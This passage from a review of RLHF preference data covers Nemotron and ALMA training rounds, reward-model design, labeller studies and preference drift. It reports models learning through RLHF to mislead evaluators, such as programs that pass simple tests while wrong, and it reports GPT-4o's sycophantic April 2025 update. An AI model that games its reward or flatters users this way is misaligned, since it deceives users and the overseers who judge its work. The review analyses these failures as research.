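If the reward model scores A half a point above B and β is 0.1, RPO trains the policy to multiply the odds of A against B by e^5, or about 150, and no more. This target limits the change in a single round. But NVIDIA reset the reference model π₀ to the latest policy before each round. If the same pair appeared in all three rounds and training reached its target each time, the odds would grow by a factor of e^15, or about three million. Any error in the half-point difference would compound in the same way.

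Most of the improvement came in the first RPO round. The third added little, and the MT-Bench score fell slightly, though with 80 prompts this could be chance. The clearest gains were on tasks where NVIDIA could label responses without relying on the reward model, by checking the answers in maths and by running a program for some instruction-following responses. NVIDIA ran only three rounds, so the results provide little evidence of how long the 10,000 human annotations could have remained useful.

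The 98% figure understates how much the model depended on human work. The first synthetic data came from Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, another company's model already trained to follow instructions. Later data came from intermediate Nemotron models, each built on a newer and better pretrained model. NVIDIA also used real users' prompts and several existing datasets. For ALMA, Yasunaga and colleagues generated every synthetic response in all ten rounds with models they had trained themselves, which makes ALMA a better test of what a small dataset can do. But the 5,000 seed answers came from an existing collection, and if other AI models helped to write them, ALMA benefited from outside systems too.

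### How later Nemotron models use human comparisons

NVIDIA later switched from these 10,000 annotations to other data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (May 2025) introduced new human comparisons covering more tasks and languages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (December 2025) describes a reward model trained on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and a subset of about 140,000 public votes from the Arena website.

The new reward model is *generative*, meaning it writes out its reasoning before scoring. It reads two responses, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and then ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Training penalises the distance between its answers and the human labels. If people scored the responses 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the model answers 3, 3 and 3, it is off by one each time and loses three points. NVIDIA cites evidence that such models generalise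 better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder to exploit. If this is right, old comparisons should stay useful for longer, but NVIDIA does not report the reward model's accuracy on Nano's own responses as training proceeds.

During RLHF, Nano generated 16 responses per prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgements, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a ring and compared each one with the next, which took 16.

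Later reports reuse the same human data to train other policies. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) uses Nano's RLHF dataset and the same type of reward model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026) places RLHF after two stages of reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the policy has already changed considerably by the time the reward model scores it. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026), NVIDIA trains separate specialist models and then combines their skills in one student model.

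*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026) reports that NVIDIA reused the reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra with a different policy. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reports that NVIDIA trained a new variant of that reward model, and that the RLHF data for the Super model included "newly collected preference data". The description doesn't give the number of new comparisons, or identify who made them or which models wrote the responses, so it is unclear whether this was a refresh in the sense used here.

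Human preferences also reach the final Nemotron 3.5 Super less directly than in ordinary RLHF. The reward model trains a specialist, called the alignment teacher, and the student then learns from this teacher. The student writes a response, and training makes each token more probable if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and less probable if the teacher assigns it a lower one. The alignment teacher supervised 20% of the prompts in the first stage of this process and 30% in the second, or about 15,000 prompts in total. The student would tend to learn any bad habit that the teacher picked up from the reward model.

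Nobody outside NVIDIA can calculate the human share for these models without counts. The reports do show that NVIDIA, which is known for its synthetic data, still gathered new human preferences between 2024 and 2025. Meta's chatbot project, which ended in 2025, collected comparisons in every cycle. These decisions suggest that developers see some value in new comparisons, but they may have collected them more to cover new languages and tasks than to correct an outdated reward model.

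### Which final models people tested

These reports rarely include tests with human judges. The ALMA paper has none, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists only automatic benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 as the judge for open-ended chat. NVIDIA used an internal chat benchmark to measure the progress of the alignment teacher in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*.

Yuan and colleagues ran a small human test on 50 prompts, comparing the answers from each version of their model with those from a model trained only on the 3,200 seed answers. Three of the researchers judged each pair without being told which model had written which answer, and the majority decided. Later versions won more often, which matched GPT-4's judgments. But the later answers were much longer, so the judges may have guessed which model wrote them, and 50 prompts are too few to measure the size of the improvement.

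NVIDIA's test of Nemotron-4 340B was larger and used trained annotators, who rated responses to 136 prompts. NVIDIA converted the ratings into wins, ties and losses against a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Nemotron won 28.2% of the time, tied 46.6% and lost 25.2%. These percentages fit 408 judgements, or three per prompt. The three-point difference between wins and losses is smaller than its standard error of about 3.6 points, so the two models were roughly equal.

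The annotators also judged Nemotron's answers to be too long less often than GPT-4's (20% against 26%), which is some evidence that the policy had not learned to raise its reward score by writing longer answers. However, they judged only the final model, so the test cannot show whether people's opinion of the model rose over the three RPO rounds or only the reward model's scores did.

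## Studies of labellers: when new human labels fail to correct the model

NVIDIA's annotators could compare Nemotron with GPT-4 only as well as they could spot each model's mistakes. New comparisons likewise correct a reward model only if people notice what the current policy does wrong. This may get harder once the policy has been trained for several rounds to produce responses people approve of.

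### Errors that labellers can't see

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version against a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another against a general reward model built from public votes on chatbot answers.

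In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs. A pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew which version of the model had written the answer or program, and both earned more for correct judgements.

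| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The readers in the first row ended up with an error rate above 50%, which is worse than guessing between two answers. Depending on the case, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Nor did evaluators try less hard, since readers used the full three minutes both times and students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

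These were judgements of single answers, but a simple model shows what they could mean for comparisons. Suppose a labeller compares a right answer with a wrong one and picks the one that looks correct, tossing a coin if both do or neither does. If labellers accept a share a of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

P(labeller picks the right answer) = ½ + (a − f)/2

Suppose a is 70% both before and after training. With the general reward model, f rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, so labellers would pick the right answer 62% of the time before RLHF and 50% afterwards. New labels from these labellers after RLHF would add almost no information about correctness.

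The programming task shows most clearly how this happens. Incorrect programs from the trained policy often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although those tests were never used in training. Training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, which are the kind people write. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on their tests even more.

New labels can fail to correct the model even when labellers are as careful as before. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers contain a serious error, and labellers can see it in ten of them. Training against a reward model built on their choices removes the ten visible errors, so the same labellers go from catching half of the errors to catching none. They then judge the remaining flawed answers as good ones in new comparisons, and because every batch of labels shares this bias, it keeps adding up over rounds.

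### How realistic the experiment was

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded convincing. The policy saw only the opening of the passage, which in about 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore had little incentive to answer correctly.

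They reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy reached about 70%. This run also used a newer language model and different prompts. When they kept those changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They had no human evaluators and didn't rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

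Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that a reward model without the passage stands in for labellers who have no time to check a long text. This reply has some merit, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators had three minutes.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces policies like these, but not the finding that people accepted more wrong answers. The risk is probably greatest when neither the reward model nor the labeller can check an answer, and much smaller when the policy can raise its score by answering correctly.

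### What helps labellers find errors

Better checking works, at least on tasks with verifiable answers. Wen and colleagues also trained policies using true correctness as the reward, determined by several untimed readers or by the full set of about 34 tests per program. These policies were correct more often, and they misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

Even a little more checking could help. In one example, an incorrect program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. Three tests drawn at random from the dataset would have shown that it was wrong about 98% of the time.

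AI tools could supply such tests or point out possible flaws for a labeller to check. Wen and colleagues list several methods, including written critiques and debates between models, but note that most studies hadn't tried them on subtle, misleading errors. In their own experiment, an automatic detector was little better than chance on the programs that misled people, although it had been nearly perfect at recognising flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

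When labellers can see a fault, new comparisons can be part of an effective correction. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's chatbots often answered Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model favoured English responses. Anyone who reads Hindi can spot this error immediately, unlike an invented statistic. Meta collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model's preference and added examples of the failure to the policy's training data. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%, though the report doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

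### Several labels per pair

Random mistakes are easier to handle than shared ones, but they can hide the effect of a refresh. Meta's researchers had three annotators judge each response pair in a sample from user conversations. They trained reward models on three versions of the labels and tested them on other pairs. Each cell below gives accuracy against one randomly chosen label per pair, then accuracy on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

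| Training labels | Model that scores each response separately | Model that reads both responses together |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained baseline) | 59.0% / 66.8% | 59.1% / 67.1% |
| Only pairs with full agreement | 59.0% / 70.9% | 60.6% / 72.9% |
| All three labels, including conflicting ones | 58.9% / 70.6% | 61.5% / 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% / 71.0% | 60.7% / 72.5% |

For the model that scores responses separately, training raised accuracy by about four points on examples where annotators agreed, but by at most 1.2 points on single labels. A developer who tested only on single labels might conclude that the new data had no effect.

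The table suggests one reason. If the untrained model was only guessing on disputed pairs, annotators agreed on about 54% of pairs (0.54 × 66.8% + 0.46 × 50% ≈ 59%). A four-point gain on agreed pairs and no gain on disputed pairs would raise accuracy on single labels by about two points, which chance can easily hide in a small test set.

Training was much less sensitive to disagreement. One random label per pair gave about the same results as full agreement, with a third of the annotation work per pair, so it makes sense to spend extra reviews on the test set first. The researchers warn that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement in training too.

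Having several labellers review each answer doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake. In Wen and colleagues' study, each evaluator accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF with the task-specific reward model and 65% afterwards. A majority vote among three independent evaluators would have lowered the first rate to 37% but raised the second to 72%.

### Thumbs-up ratings from users

Ratings from users cost almost nothing and always concern the latest model, so they look like an ideal refresh. Meta trained models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs-up ratings, and found that optimising directly for them was unsafe for several reasons:

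- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the ratings favoured flattery.
- They often ignored an early clarifying question and rated the final answer, so the ratings favoured long answers over questions.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests. A model could therefore predict a rating from the topic alone.
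- The models relied too much on the mood of earlier messages, which the latest response didn't cause.

Comparisons avoid much of this because both responses follow the same conversation, so the topic, the timing and the earlier messages can't give either one an advantage. Thumbs-up ratings don't control for these factors, and they come only from users who choose to rate.

Meta kept two of these models, which predicted thumbs-up ratings and whether the user would continue the conversation. It used their predictions only as additional scores when selecting responses for supervised training. The researchers say this helped keep the reward model's win rates below 70%, but they report no user trial that tests this change alone.

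### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

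A small shift in weights can change which answer the training favours. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. The second mix gives more weight to recent human feedback, but it trains the policy towards a different goal.

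The tests before release had the same weakness. Users in a small trial liked the new model, and OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably also reward it in a trial that measures whether they like the model.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company published no experiment that separates these causes. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

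In response, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let expert judgement block a launch even when the metrics are good. The testers were right to have doubts this time, which is some evidence for the policy. But they were more worried about tone and style, and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. We also can't tell from one case how often such doubts would be false alarms.

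Ordinary comparisons can also be short-sighted. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people judge a response before they know its consequences. Advice to resign from a job may look excellent in the chat and much worse a month later. A later judgement could correct the first one, but by then the policy may have changed again.

### When people's preferences change

As noted earlier, developers can allow for changing preferences by giving older comparisons less weight. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) do this by multiplying the DPO loss on each comparison by

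γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time of the comparison, T is the present, and γ is between 0 and 1. In their main language model tests, the data covered 100 time steps and γ was 0.95. A comparison's weight then halves about every 14 steps, and the oldest ones have 0.6% of the weight of the newest. With 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over time, the effective sample size is about 3,850.

The researchers simulated sudden changes by having one reward model label the earlier comparisons and another label the later ones. When most preferences reversed shortly before the present, their method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than standard DPO. In another test, opinions moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Their method's accuracy stayed above 60%, compared with about 55% for standard DPO.

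These were extreme changes. If 80% of the comparisons predate the change and 90% of preferences reverse, 72% of the training labels contradict current preferences, so standard DPO learns the outdated ones. In the tests with two reward models, the methods did about equally well when 70% or fewer of the preferences reversed. They also did equally well when nothing changed, so down-weighting did little harm there, though those tests had thousands of recent comparisons.

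It is harder to establish how much real people's preferences change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated choice 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard.

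Much of this looks like noise. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, and agreement between these models fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). But among the least consistent participants (about 38% of the total), a model trained on one session became less accurate over time in three of four tests. Kidney allocation differs greatly from rating chatbot answers, and two weeks is a short time, so these figures are only a rough guide to a year-old dataset.

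Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting when preferences have really changed, and training methods that tolerate noise when they haven't. Old comparisons are worth keeping if preferences haven't changed, and often even if they have. If 20% of the old labels are now wrong, scattered at random, then by a common approximation 10,000 old comparisons are about as useful as 10,000 × (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 3,600 new ones without errors. If the changes all concern one topic, it is better to discard only the old comparisons on that topic.

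Developers can estimate how much labellers' judgements have changed by repeating some old pairs in each new batch. If labellers contradict their own answers 15% of the time within a day and 16% after six months, their judgements have changed little. If the second figure is 30%, the old labels need review. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for this kind of drift.

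Choices alone don't show why people changed. Some participants in the kidney study considered fewer factors in later sessions, which could mean that they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Asking them for reasons would help tell these explanations apart.

Stable guidelines also keep old comparisons useful. Meta's researchers credit their stable guidelines with keeping the loss of accuracy on earlier batches small, although they had no comparison group whose instructions changed. They did adjust the guidelines, along with the data mixture, after emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. Emoji use then fell over the next three versions.

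A reward model might also adapt to new preferences from a handful of examples, without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give the model a few of a person's choices and have it predict the next one. They prove that choices alone can leave an error even with unlimited examples, and that adding the time each choice took can remove it. A quick choice suggests a strong preference, which fits Keswani and colleagues' finding that people were somewhat less consistent about choices they took longer to make. The proof covers a very simple one-layer model, so larger models may need response times less.

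### Labellers who use AI tools

A labeller who pastes both responses into a chatbot and copies its verdict produces a synthetic label that the dataset records as human. This makes the share of human labels look higher than it is. If the chatbot is the policy or a closely related model, the label may repeat the errors that the new labels were meant to correct.

Copied verdicts also make it less useful to collect several labels per pair. Suppose 30% of labels come from the same chatbot, which always gives the same verdict on a given pair. With three labels per pair, the chatbot supplies at least two of them 22% of the time, and so decides the majority verdict on those pairs by itself. Agreement between labellers would also rise, which a developer could mistake for better quality.

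Developers could catch some of this copying by including test pairs on which popular chatbots are known to choose wrongly, or by asking labellers to explain their choices, though a chatbot can write explanations too. Banning AI tools altogether would rule out their most promising use, helping people find errors they would otherwise miss. A tool that runs 30 tests on a program or finds the relevant paragraph in a long passage gives the labeller evidence to judge, whereas one that picks the better response replaces the judgement the developer is paying for.
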